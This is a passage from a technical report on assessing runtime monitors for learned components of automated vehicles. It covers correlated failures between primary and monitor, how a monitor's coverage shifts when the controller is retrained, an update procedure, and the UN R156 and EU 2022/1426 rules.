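| Night, rain | 1,000 | 150 | 200 | 90 | 30 | 3 |
| All | 20,000 | 500 | 740 | 180 | 18.5 | 9.7 |

If the two components failed independently, their joint failure rate would be the product of their individual failure rates. The observed joint rate is 9.7 times that. Predicting joint failures separately for each of the three conditions and adding the results gives 45 instead of 18.5, so differences between the conditions explain a factor of 2.4. The remaining factor of 4 has some other cause, such as shared training data or a kind of pedestrian that both networks handle poorly. To identify the cause, engineers should examine the 180 images on which both components failed.

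An assessor needs both the ratio and the share of the primary's failures that the monitor misses, because a weak monitor can have a low ratio. The ratio is 10 by day and only 3 in night rain, but the monitor misses 20% of the primary's failures by day and 60% in night rain. The ratio in night rain cannot exceed 5, however strongly the failures depend on each other, because the joint failures cannot exceed the primary's 150.

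Machine-learning researchers often report a different measure, error consistency. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unfamiliar images for vision models, explains how to calculate it:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

κ compares how often two components agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, with how often they would agree if they were independent. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 is the maximum. For the table above, κ is only 0.27, which could seem harmless even though the components fail together almost ten times as often as they would if they were independent. A safety case should therefore report joint failures directly.

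In *LAION-C*, κ between people and vision models ranges from 0.15 to 0.45. Their mistakes are largely different, which supports using human reviewers to establish the truth, but still overlap more than chance would explain.

Held-out data contain few rare demands, so the assessor should also ask for tests on demands that are likely to be hard for both components. Engineers can start with the joint failures in the table. If many of these involve pedestrians in dark clothing, engineers can collect or stage more such encounters in night rain and measure how often the monitor misses the primary's failures. As with targeted audits of a log, the assessor must weight the result by how often such encounters occur in operation.

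### A conventional monitor on a separate sensor

The running example pairs a conventionally programmed lidar monitor with a learned controller. Training data are not a common cause of failure here, unless the labels came from lidar or engineers tuned the monitor's alarm threshold on the controller's training recordings. More likely common causes are weather, calibration and the software that handles sensor data before either component uses them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* gives frozen frames and delayed data as examples. A joint error table split by weather provides evidence about the first cause, and injecting calibration and timing faults provides evidence about the other two.

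The developers of a conventional monitor can state exactly what it will detect. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a lidar program with a proven detection limit. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.1 metres, for example, the guarantee at 50 metres would cover obstacles at least 0.6 metres high. An assessor can then concentrate on lower obstacles, where the guarantee does not apply, and measure how often the controller overlooks them.

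Ferreira and colleagues point out that checks with a separate sensor are effective mainly for tasks with a geometric component. Lidar can detect an object in the road, but simple sensor signals are not enough to check a purely semantic task, such as identifying the type of road sign in a camera image.

### Multiplying camera and lidar failure rates

Some developers want separate sensors to do more than catch errors. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimates that testing a complete sensing system directly would take more than 10⁹ hours of driving, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. To avoid this, it assumes that the mistakes of any two sensing subsystems are "one sided c-approximate independent", which means that

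P(both fail) ≤ c × p₁ × p₂

for some modest constant c. The assumption applies separately to missed objects and to ghosts, which are detections of objects that don't exist.

The 2017 paper bases this assumption on physics. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and irrelevant metal objects cause errors in radar but not cameras. In fog, heavy rain and snow, cameras tend to miss objects, while lidar may detect particles in the air and report objects that aren't there. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) recommends dividing the sensors into a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel, each able to operate the car alone. If a developer fuses all the sensors into one channel instead, their fields of view overlap but the sensing subsystems are not independent.

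Separating the camera and radar channels is sensible engineering, since mud on a camera lens does not stop the radar. But designing a system to drive with either channel does not establish a value for c, the ratio in the joint error table.

Suppose the target is 10⁻⁹ joint failures per hour, counting each hour as one demand. If c is 1, each channel may fail about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, and 95,000 hours without a failure would demonstrate this with 95% confidence. If c is 25, as in the fog example, each channel may fail only about 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which would take about 475,000 hours to demonstrate. Both tests are feasible. But to show from driving that c is no more than 25 at these rates, the developer would have to show that the joint rate is no more than 10⁻⁹, which takes three billion hours. The assumption therefore reduces testing only if the evidence for c comes from a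 source other than driving.

Joint error tables and staged hard demands can supply some of that evidence, but they measure c where failures are common, and c may be different where failures are rare. The physical argument also has gaps. Fog can hide an obstacle from lidar as well as create ghosts. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar algorithms both have trouble separating stationary objects from the background, so both may overlook the same object. If one channel uses a camera and the other uses radar and lidar, this shared weakness raises the failure rate of the radar-lidar channel rather than c. Labels, upstream software and calibration can affect both channels and so raise c.

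*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) examined the independence assumption using neural networks on simple classification problems and concluded that redundancy does not necessarily solve the testing problem. Those networks were far simpler than a car's sensing channels, so the result does not provide an estimate of c, but it is a reason to demand evidence of independence.

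The two channels also need the same definition of failure. The 2020 paper discusses whether a sensor has failed if it misses an object a mile away, or identifies an object in 59 of 60 frames, and proposes ignoring errors that don't affect safety. This rule is reasonable for a whole car, but in a single channel, a late detection may be harmless only because the other channel has already made the car brake. If the developer leaves such cases out of a channel's failure rate, the product of the two rates will be too low.

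### Letting the monitor use the learned component's output

A simple lidar monitor often brakes unnecessarily because it cannot determine whether an obstacle is in the car's lane. A learned lane detector could provide that information, but designers normally keep unverified outputs away from the monitor, and Bansal and colleagues read ISO 26262 and DO-178C as prohibiting their use. In *Synergistic Simplex*, they propose allowing it under stated conditions.

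In this design, information flows both ways between the learned controller and the monitor. If the controller proposes an action that violates a safety constraint, the monitor sends back the constraint and the controller generates a new proposal. The monitor checks that one too, and brakes if it also fails. Sending this feedback to the controller is safe as long as the check never accepts an unsafe action and braking always remains possible, because no unchecked action reaches the wheels.

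In the other direction, the monitor receives lane boundaries from the learned component. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away. This is riskier because a wrong lane boundary can make the monitor ignore a real danger.

Bansal and colleagues draw the system as a graph, with an arrow from each function to those that depend on it. The monitor for obstacle detection may use a learned output only if no path of arrows leads from that output to obstacle detection, or from obstacle detection to that output. They prove that using an upstream output would break the guarantee, because one fault could then cause errors in both the obstacle detector and the monitor. They also exclude downstream outputs, because using one would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

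If the lane boundaries are correct and the learned obstacle detector fails, the monitor still prevents the collision. The proof also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or at least not approaching.

If lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, the guarantee does not apply. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error alone leads to an unsafe action, f₂ the same for a missed obstacle with no monitor, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the monitor. When both functions fail, the probability of an unsafe action is as follows. The last column uses invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 for f₁, f₂ and f₃:

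| Design | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.92 |
| Monitor that ignores lanes | f₁ | 0.20 |
| Monitor that uses learned lanes | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.56 |

Bansal and colleagues describe the extra risk as marginal, but in this example it almost triples the probability. They argue that a car with wrong lane boundaries is in danger anyway, just as it would be with broken brakes. That is true if the error lasts, but during a brief error, a monitor that ignores lanes would still have stopped the car for the obstacle.

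How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together, which the paper's definition of "independent" does not cover. Two functions with no path between them may still use the same inputs. In the main experiment, a single end-to-end network, TransFuser++, produces both the obstacle detections and the lane boundaries from the same camera and lidar data. Low sun on a wet road could cause errors in both at once. An assessor should therefore ask for a table showing how often lane errors and missed obstacles occur separately and together.

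Bansal and colleagues assume correct lane boundaries throughout their experiments, so the results do not show what happens when the boundaries are wrong. They ran each design ten times in each of two simulated situations, both in clear daylight without traffic. With an undetected obstacle in its lane, the car without a monitor crashed every time and the monitored cars never did. With the obstacle in the next lane, the car finished its route in seven of ten runs if the monitor used lane boundaries, compared with one of ten if it did not. This is good evidence that using lane boundaries reduces needless stops. However, ten runs without a crash are consistent with a crash probability of up to 26% at 95% confidence, so the safety claim depends on the proof and its assumptions.

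### A second learned model

If the monitor is also a neural network and does much the same task as the primary component, every common cause of failure from training applies. Ferreira and colleagues mention that such networks can differ in architecture (the arrangement of their layers) or in the aspects of the data they learn. Researchers have recently measured how much their errors still overlap.

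Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven object detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. For each of the 21 possible pairs, they published figures that give the share of objects on which both detectors were wrong and the share on which at least one was. The sum of these shares equals the sum of the two error rates. The product of the rates is largest when they are equal, so the figures also give a minimum for the ratio of joint errors to independence:

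| Pair | Both wrong | Average error rate | Share of errors in common | Ratio, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 18.8% | 77% | 4.1 |
| SSD and YOLOv5n | 15.8% | 22.8% | 69% | 3.0 |
| RetinaNet and FCOS | 8.7% | 16.9% | 51% | 3.0 |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 19.6% | 36% | 1.8 |

No pair of detectors was close to independent. Two versions of the YOLO detector shared about three quarters of their errors, while the best pair shared about a third. Using different architectures helped on average but not reliably. SSD and YOLOv5n come from different families but had the highest joint error rate of all pairs.

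Nagao and Machida also ran one network on several cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart. With five cameras, the network was wrong on every view for 9.7% of objects. Two different networks using one camera were both wrong on 9.6%, so adding one network reduced shared errors about as much as adding four cameras. Five different networks were all wrong on 4.4% of objects. If they had erred independently, each on a fifth of the objects, the figure would have been about 0.03%.

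These errors include false detections as well as missed objects, and most would not endanger anyone. The ratios measure how much ordinary errors overlap in one simulated town, and rare, dangerous errors may overlap to a different degree.

*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compared ten neural networks that classify the pixels of hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light, and found that some pixels were misclassified by every network. Of the pixels that at least one network got wrong, 30% were misclassified by seven or more. In one run, all ten failed on the same 1,779 pixels, almost all of which belonged to two classes of ground cover. An eleventh network of the same kind would probably not have helped much with those pixels, but a test restricted to the two classes would have exposed the problem quickly.

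In the same study, the average overlap between two models' errors was 0.471 across all ten models and 0.537 among the four strongest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate language models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Better networks fail less often, but their errors may overlap more, so an assessor who measured the overlap on early versions should not assume that it will stay the same as both networks improve.

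Buying the monitor from another company may not make its failures more independent of the primary component's. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), when at least one of two copies of the same language model failed a mission, both failed 90% of the time. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced the dependence between failures in all six comparisons. Choosing the two different models from different vendors brought no further measurable benefit.

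Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, looked for the causes of correlated errors. They trained several kinds of model on the same 2,000 small photographs and compared their errors on 500 others. The errors of two convolutional networks, the usual type for images, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of model. Li and colleagues left the models unoptimised to save computing time and get more errors, so the strength of the correlations may differ in production systems.

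One experiment compared image classifiers built on different pretrained networks, but it measured only their average error rates. Classifiers built on one network made fewer errors than those built on another, whatever the task. A weakness in a pretrained network therefore affects every classifier built on it. The experiment cannot show whether two classifiers built on the same network fail on the same images, which is the evidence needed to judge whether a primary component and its monitor fail independently.

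An assessor can look for shared causes before any test, if both developers keep records of where their data came from:

| Record | What the assessor compares |
|---|---|
| Training data | Places, dates, weather and vehicles, and any recordings that both teams used |
| Labels | Who or what made them, and under which instructions |
| Pretrained weights | Name and version of the starting network, and its own training data |
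| Simulator | Version, and its models of weather, sensors and pedestrians |
| Tuning data | The recordings that each team used to choose thresholds or compare versions |

The assessor can use such records to choose which groups to examine in the joint error table. If both networks learned from recordings made in one sunny city, for instance, the table needs a row for snow. The records do not measure dependence, and two networks whose records show nothing in common can still be prone to fail on the same demands.

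A developer who uses two third-party models may not know that they share an ancestor, so gaps in the records of the models' origins are a reason for caution. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The paper found no publicly stated connection between them.

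### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Many monitors for neural networks use out-of-distribution detection instead of repeating the primary component's task. They compare each input, or the network's internal response to it, with the training data and raise an alarm if it looks unfamiliar. This approach is attractive because networks tend to do worse on unfamiliar inputs and developers can build the detector without examples of failures.

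Detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with photographs brightened in steps. As the brightness increased, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55% and 38%. At 80%, it is unclear whether the images count as unfamiliar, and a detector that rejected them all would discard four correct answers for every wrong one. A classifier also makes errors on ordinary images, which a detector of unfamiliar inputs is supposed to accept.

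Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. They used 54 scenarios, combining 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two network architectures. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, on which the classifier is wrong by definition, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most scenarios. It missed more when the images were distorted or altered by an attacker.

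The share of missed errors could be far higher in operation than in testing. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every image of a new kind of object. If half of the test images show new objects, a detector that flags all of those images and no others catches 95% of the classifier's errors. If only 1% of images show new objects, as might happen on the road, the same detector catches 17%. An assessor should therefore check what mix of inputs was used to calculate a coverage figure.

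Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by whether they reject the primary's errors. The six monitors they compared ranked differently under the two criteria, so the criterion affects which monitor a developer would choose. They also found that building the monitor only from training images that the network classifies correctly raises the share of errors it catches from 75% to 77% on average, with a slight loss of precision (the share of its alarms that are correct).

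Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied the recommended criterion to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network was wrong on 20% of 2,212 test images. They gave it three monitors. One checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the intended operating conditions. Another compares simple image properties, such as brightness, with the training images. The last examines the network's own internal features. Their results work out as follows:

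| Monitor | Share of wrong outputs rejected | Share of correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Internal features | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same percentage in both columns. On this test, the check of image properties was barely better than random rejection. Only the monitor of internal features clearly distinguished errors from correct outputs, but it missed four out of five errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

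A monitor that relies on the primary's internal features has an obvious common cause, which is the primary itself. Dario and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the images:

| Noise | Runway network wrong | Errors caught by the monitor of internal features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Small | 32% | 12% |
| Medium | 60% | 6% |
| Large | 82% | 6% |

As the network got worse, the monitor became less able to detect the network's errors, though not with every distortion. Blur left the monitor's coverage roughly unchanged, and extreme brightness raised it to 34%. The check of image properties caught every error at the two higher noise levels, but only by rejecting every image. The assessor needs results like these for each condition that might disturb the primary component.

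Guerin and colleagues compared a monitor that used the primary's features with one that had its own separately trained network. On a mixture of normal and brightened photographs, the separate monitor caught 57% of the primary's errors but also rejected 45% of its correct outputs, which is only a little better than chance. The monitor that used the primary's features rejected 23% of both errors and correct outputs, which is no better than chance. The separate monitor's higher catch rate is therefore weak evidence that separation made it better at detecting errors.

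The check of operating conditions follows aviation guidance. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA defines a learned component's operational design domain as the conditions under which it should work, including environment, geography and time of day. Dario and colleagues report that EASA recommends training data that represent this domain and stresses the need to detect data outside the training distribution.

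This is good advice for a single component, but it can create a common cause of failure if the primary and monitor teams both collect data from the same description of the domain. Any condition the description omits will then be missing from both datasets. An assessor should ask who wrote the description and whether anyone compared it with recordings from real operation when applying any document on machine learning, such as EASA's guidance, ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles or ARP6983/ED-324 for aircraft.

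### From image errors to accidents

Most of these experiments count errors in single images, but a safety claim is about what the vehicle does. Guerin and colleagues examined the difference between image errors and vehicle behavior in a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and a learned detector was supposed to trigger emergency braking. A monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared too suddenly to be plausible. They ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and glare.

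| Measure | Judged by image errors | Judged by accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the hazard removed | 76% | 50% |
| Loss of availability | 6.5% | 80% |

The monitor looks excellent when evaluated on images, but it prevented half of the accidents and made the car almost useless. Availability fell so much because the simulation ended as soon as the car braked, so one early false alarm eliminated all the remaining driving time. Each run had 220 frames, so if even 1% of frames independently caused a false alarm, only 11% of runs would finish without one.

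The 50% figure is also uncertain. Eight of the runs without the monitor (about 15%) had accidents, and the monitor prevented four of them. With so few cases, the true share prevented could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

In another test by Guerin and colleagues, a drone had to choose a place for an emergency landing. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when judged by its ability to reject dangerous places, but about a third when judged by where the drone finally landed, because wrongly rejecting a safe place sometimes left the drone with no other safe choice.

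Ferreira and colleagues cite a comparison in which simulation revealed safety violations that tests on stored data had missed. A developer with a joint error table should therefore replay its joint failures in a simulator that models the whole vehicle's response. Some will be harmless, such as when both networks overlook a pedestrian for one frame at 80 metres. Engineers should also replay the demands on which the monitor was right, to check that its alarms came in time.

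## Reassessing the monitor after the primary is retrained

A joint error table describes one version of each component. Developers retrain a learned controller whenever they have new driving data, but they usually leave a simple monitor alone because they have already verified it. According to Terrosi and colleagues, the monitor's coverage depends on the controller as well as the monitor, so retraining the controller can change it. They therefore reject the shortcut of keeping the old coverage figure, measuring only the new controller's failure rate, and multiplying that rate by 1 − coverage, although this would take far less testing than measuring the accident rate of the whole car.

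### Why coverage belongs to a pair

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, model a primary and a "checker", their word for the part of a monitor that detects errors. The checker's input consists of the demand and the primary's output. Two primaries can respond differently to the same demand, so a checker may receive inputs with one primary that never occur with the other.

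Popov and Strigini give the example of a program that calculates the sine of a number x between 0 and 2. The checker raises an alarm if the result is greater than 1, or greater than x by more than a small margin. Suppose a faulty version of the program returns 1.2 whenever x is close to 1.5, where the correct answer is almost 1. The checker catches all of these errors. If the next version returns 0.5 instead, the checker catches none of them. Its coverage has fallen from 100% to zero, although the checker has not changed. Popov and Strigini conclude that coverage cannot be defined without assuming a particular primary or a distribution of possible primaries.

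The one exception is a "complete" checker with no faults. Such a checker is specified to detect every error, for example by applying the inverse calculation to the output and comparing the result with the original input, so its coverage is 100% for any primary. Littlewood and Rushby's argument for a possibly perfect monitor therefore still holds after retraining, as long as the developer measures the new primary's probability of failure on demand (pfd). The lidar monitor in the running example is only a partial checker because it misses some obstacles.

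### Averaging coverage over kinds of demand

Let θ(x) be the probability that the primary fails on demand x, and c(x) the probability that the monitor catches the failure if it happens. For a randomly drawn demand X, Popov and Strigini derive

P(missed failure) = P(primary fails) × (1 − average of c(X)) − Cov(θ(X), c(X)).

Engineers often divide demands into classes, measure coverage in each, and average the results according to how common each class is. This gives the average of c(X) in the formula. Multiplying the primary's pfd by 1 minus this average leaves out the covariance, and the error can go either way:

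| | Monitor weak in fog | Monitor strong in low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's pfd, ordinary demands (99%) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Controller's pfd, difficult demands (1%) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Coverage, ordinary demands | 99.9% | 90% |
| Coverage, difficult demands | 90% | 99% |
| Coverage averaged over demands | 99.8% | 90.1% |
| True coverage | 94.9% | 94.5% |
| Missed failures per million demands, from the average | 4 | 197 |
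| Missed failures per million demands, actual | 101 | 109 |

The first column is the earlier fog example. The second is another invented example, in which low sun dazzles the controller's camera but hardly affects the lidar. Nobody knows the sign of the covariance in advance, so the average could be either conservative or optimistic.

The monitor's overall coverage is the average of its coverage in each operating condition, weighted by that condition's share of the controller's failures. Retraining changes these shares. Suppose that new training data make the controller ten times more reliable in clear weather but no better in fog, so that it fails 1,099 times per million demands instead of 1,990. The monitor still catches 99.9% of failures in clear weather and 90% in fog, but its overall coverage falls from 94.9% to 90.9%. A developer who kept the old figure would predict 56 missed failures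 per million demands, while the actual number is 100.

That car is at least as safe as before, but less safe than the developer believes. Retraining would make it more dangerous only if the new controller made new mistakes that the monitor missed. Popov and Strigini give the example of a programmer who removes a bug whose effects the checker always caught but introduces another that it cannot detect. They say that a change is certain to help only if it fixes failures on some demands and causes none on any other. Their model implies that the remaining errors must also keep the same form, because the checker might miss a different wrong output.

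A programmer can sometimes argue from the changed lines of code that a fix has no other effects. Retraining, however, adjusts weights throughout the network and, as Terrosi and colleagues note, leaves no documentation of the change that could directly support verification.

### Coverage measured by fault injection

A good primary fails too rarely for engineers to measure the monitor's coverage quickly, so they may use fault injection to cause failures deliberately. In Popov and Strigini's model, each injected fault turns the primary into a different primary. The measured coverage is for this artificial population of primaries, and the assessor needs a reason to believe that it also applies to the real one.

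Such a reason exists for cosmic radiation, which can disturb a computer's hardware. Engineers can expose the computer to more intense radiation with the same mix of particles and the same spatial distribution. Faults then occur more often but in the same proportions, so the measured coverage should hold in normal operation. The system must have time to deal with each fault before the next one occurs, which engineers can check by comparing the fault rate with the response time.

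Popov and Strigini find no comparable argument for software faults. Each test version contains all the faults of the original plus an artificial one, and the monitor's chance of catching the artificial fault may be unrelated to its chance of catching the others. They don't trust the method even for ranking products, because the best product might happen to produce the worst test versions. They do recommend it for debugging a monitor and as a minimum test that any acceptable product should pass.

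With a learned controller, engineers might add noise to the camera images or corrupt some of the network's weights. The result can depend on which disturbance they choose. In the earlier tests of the runway network, noise lowered one monitor's coverage and extreme brightness raised it.

The simulation study by Terrosi and colleagues shows that an early, half-trained version of the same controller can be a misleading source of failures, even though it fails often and comes from the same training process.

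### Five versions of one controller

Terrosi and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. They saved its weights at five points during training, which gave them controllers C1 to C5. The lidar monitor was ordinary code and stayed the same throughout. It compared two successive scans to estimate how fast an obstacle was approaching, and braked when the obstacle came within the braking distance.

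Terrosi and colleagues planned a trip from each of the simulator's 150 locations through 15 others, and combined every trip with four levels of traffic and four random seeds, giving 2,400 scenarios. The default traffic was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Each controller drove all the scenarios without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the trips with the monitor to see which crashes it would have prevented.

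The two best controllers were C2 and C5. The table shows crashes per kilometre, with C2 before the arrow and C5 after it. The last column shows the rate a developer would have predicted for C5 from C2's coverage.

| Traffic | Controller alone | Coverage | With the monitor | Predicted for C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 | 0.070 |
| More pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 | 0.086 |
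| More vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 | 0.128 |
| More of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 | 0.143 |
| Average | 0.60 → 0.42 | 0.75 → 0.58 | 0.154 → 0.174 | 0.107 |

C5 alone was safer than C2 at every level of traffic, but the complete car crashed more often with C5. The difference was greatest with more vehicles, where C5 had 26% fewer crashes than C2 without the monitor but 18% more with it. On average, a developer who assumed that the monitor's coverage was unchanged would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%. Terrosi and colleagues explain that C2's flaws tended to cause accidents that the monitor could prevent. Further training taught the controller to handle many of those situations itself, and the monitor was less able to deal with the hazards that remained.

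The monitor still helped every version. It prevented more than half of C5's crashes at each traffic level, so the results do not support removing it.

### How much weight the study can bear

Terrosi and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but their design allows a rough check. Each controller drove 600 trips at each level of traffic and could crash only once per trip, so each coverage figure comes from at most 600 crashes. Even with only 200 crashes per figure, the fall from 0.76 to 0.57 would be about four standard errors, far too large to be chance.

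The evidence that the whole car became less safe is weaker. If every trip ended in a crash and the trips were independent, the rise in the average from 0.154 to 0.174 would be about 2.4 standard errors. In default traffic alone, the rise was only 4% and could easily be due to chance. Not every improvement made the car less safe, since it was safer with C5 than with C1, C3 or C4 at every level of traffic.

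The controller was also very immature. Even C5 crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in default traffic, and all five versions came from a single training run. Terrosi and colleagues therefore offer their numbers as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of its size or frequency in real cars. The effect can also occur with a mature controller, because any retraining can change the mix of failures, but a mature controller fails so rarely that measuring the effect would take an enormous amount of driving.

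The monitor in this setup could prevent crashes but not cause them. It raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps. At ten steps per second, a rate of 0.8% means a false alarm about every 12 seconds. A real car that braked that often would probably be hit from behind. False alarms were slightly less frequent with C5 than with C2, so counting the crashes they caused might have reduced C5's disadvantage. In other cases, counting them could increase a controller's disadvantage. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that a controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that prompt the monitor to brake hard.

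The studies of hyperspectral images and language models described earlier did not repeat the experiment, but they support the concern because they found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. However, coverage does not have to fall as the primary improves. In the noise tests of the runway network, the primary and the monitor got worse together.

Retraining the primary on the monitor's alarms is especially suspect because, like comparison testing, it may correct only the failures that the monitor already catches. Terrosi and colleagues leave to future research whether using alarms in training would worsen the loss of coverage.

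### What remains valid after an update

They conclude that developers need to assess the whole system quantitatively every time the learned component changes. This is much more work than testing the two components separately, but the developer doesn't have to start from nothing. If only the controller's weights have changed, the old evidence divides as follows:

| Evidence | Status after the update |
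|---|---|
| Proof that the monitor's program follows its rule | Valid |
| Analysis of shared power supplies, clocks and mountings | Valid |
| Sensor recordings, with a checked account of what was really there | Valid as material for replay |
| Monitor's response to a particular wrong action | Valid if the new controller takes the same action on the same demand |
| Monitor's false alarm rate | Needs a new measurement, because the controller's speed and following distance affect it |
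| Controller's failure rate | Applies only to the old version |
| Coverage and number of joint failures | Apply only to the old version |

Retraining the controller also doesn't invalidate a guarantee like the one in *Synergistic Simplex*, that the lidar will detect any obstacle above a certain height. But it can change the share of the controller's failures that involve obstacles below that height.

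### A procedure for each update

1. **Record what changed.** List the new training data and say whether any came from the monitor's alarms. If the update also changes a sensor, the map or the software that prepares the sensor data, repeat the dependent failure analysis for those parts.
2. **Replay an archive of checked demands with both versions.** Neither version may have trained on these demands. Otherwise, the new controller may simply have learned the answers. Include demands that the old controller handled correctly, because only these can reveal new failures.
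3. **Sort the controller's failures** into those the update removed, those that remain and those that are new. Run the monitor on each new failure, and on each remaining one where the controller's action has changed.
4. **Test the new pair on fresh demands.** The new controller may choose other speeds, gaps and lanes, and so get into situations that the archive does not contain. Start in simulation and on a test track, then run the new version silently in cars that another version or a person is driving.
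5. **Compare the number of joint failures with the safety claim**, separately for each important condition.

Suppose that a developer replays 100,000 archived demands. The old controller failed on 200 of them and the monitor missed ten of these failures, so the coverage was 95%. The replay gives these invented results:

| Controller's failures | Number | Missed by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by the update | 110 | 1 |
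| Remaining | 90 | 9 |
| New | 30 | 6 |

The new controller fails on 120 demands, 40% fewer than before. If the monitor's coverage were unchanged, it would miss six of these failures. It misses 15, so its coverage is now 87.5%. The update removed one joint failure and added six. If additions and removals were equally likely, the probability of a result at least this unfavourable would be about 6%. The replay gives the developer no grounds for keeping the old claim, though it doesn't prove that the car has become less safe.

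The comparison is more sensitive than two separate tests because it leaves out the nine joint failures that both versions share. It also gives engineers six cases to study. If all six involve cyclists at dusk, for example, the next fresh tests should include many more such encounters.

A tester can detect a large fall in coverage quickly if the controller fails often. With 50 crashes of C5 in default traffic, which would have taken about 170 kilometres of simulated driving, a tester would have had an 87% chance of rejecting the hypothesis that coverage with C5 equalled C2's 0.76, at the usual 5% significance level. If the controller fails dangerously only once in 10,000 hours, the earlier fleet of 3,000 robotaxis would need a little over eight days to produce 50 failures, and would be carrying passengers while the coverage was still unknown.

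Frequent updates also limit how strong a claim about joint failures can be. If that fleet receives a new controller every 30 days, each version drives 1.8 million hours. Even with no joint failures, this supports a limit of only about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at 95% confidence. The limit of 10⁻⁷ discussed earlier needs 30 million hours, so each version would be replaced long before it had driven enough. To support a stronger claim, the developer has to update less often or justify applying evidence from one version to another. Replay results from earlier updates would help justify this because they show how much coverage changed.

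### When to withdraw the claim

The coverage figure should lapse as soon as the controller's weights change, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Popov and Strigini point out that a change in the primary can, in principle, move coverage to any value between 0 and 1. Until new tests are complete, the developer can rely only on joint failures not outnumbering the controller's own failures, which gives a partial monitor no credit.

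The developer should not release the update if the upper limit on joint failures exceeds the claim in any condition where the car may drive. The same applies if the replay shows a joint failure of a kind that the safety case rules out, or if a new sensor makes the archive unusable and no fresh tests replace it. A better average does not justify overriding these rules, since C5 also had a better average than C2 when it drove alone.

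After release, the safety performance indicators described earlier can show that the new coverage figure is wrong. The developer can then return the fleet to the previous version of the primary, whose records become relevant again if the monitor, the sensors and the conditions of use have not changed. This is possible only if the developer has kept that version and can install it quickly.

### Approval rules for updates in 2026

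UN Regulation No. 156 covers vehicles that permit software updates. It applies both to the manufacturer's system for managing updates and to each type of vehicle, according to *Software updates*, a page by RDW, the Dutch approval authority. Zastrow (2021), of the car maker Stellantis, writes that the manufacturer has to record the purpose of every update, the systems it may affect, any effect on approved requirements, and confirmation that it has been adequately verified and validated. The regulation also includes the question of whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification", according to a copy on Lexploria, a legal research site.

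This is the right question to ask about coverage. However, the manufacturer answers it first, and coverage affects the answer only if the original test results included a coverage figure. C5 would have looked like a clear improvement in any test of the controller alone, so a manufacturer could sincerely conclude that the earlier results still applied to the car.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It requires updates to follow Regulation No. 156 and approved software to have an identification number. The software version must also be identifiable for each event the vehicle records, such as a collision or the start of an emergency manoeuvre. An assessor can therefore separate the records by software version, which every calculation in this section requires.

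Under the regulation, if a manufacturer seeks a new approval to distinguish software versions, duplicate tests should be avoided where possible, in agreement with the authority. This makes sense for brake tests, but repeating a coverage test after retraining is not duplication, because the monitor is now checking a different controller.

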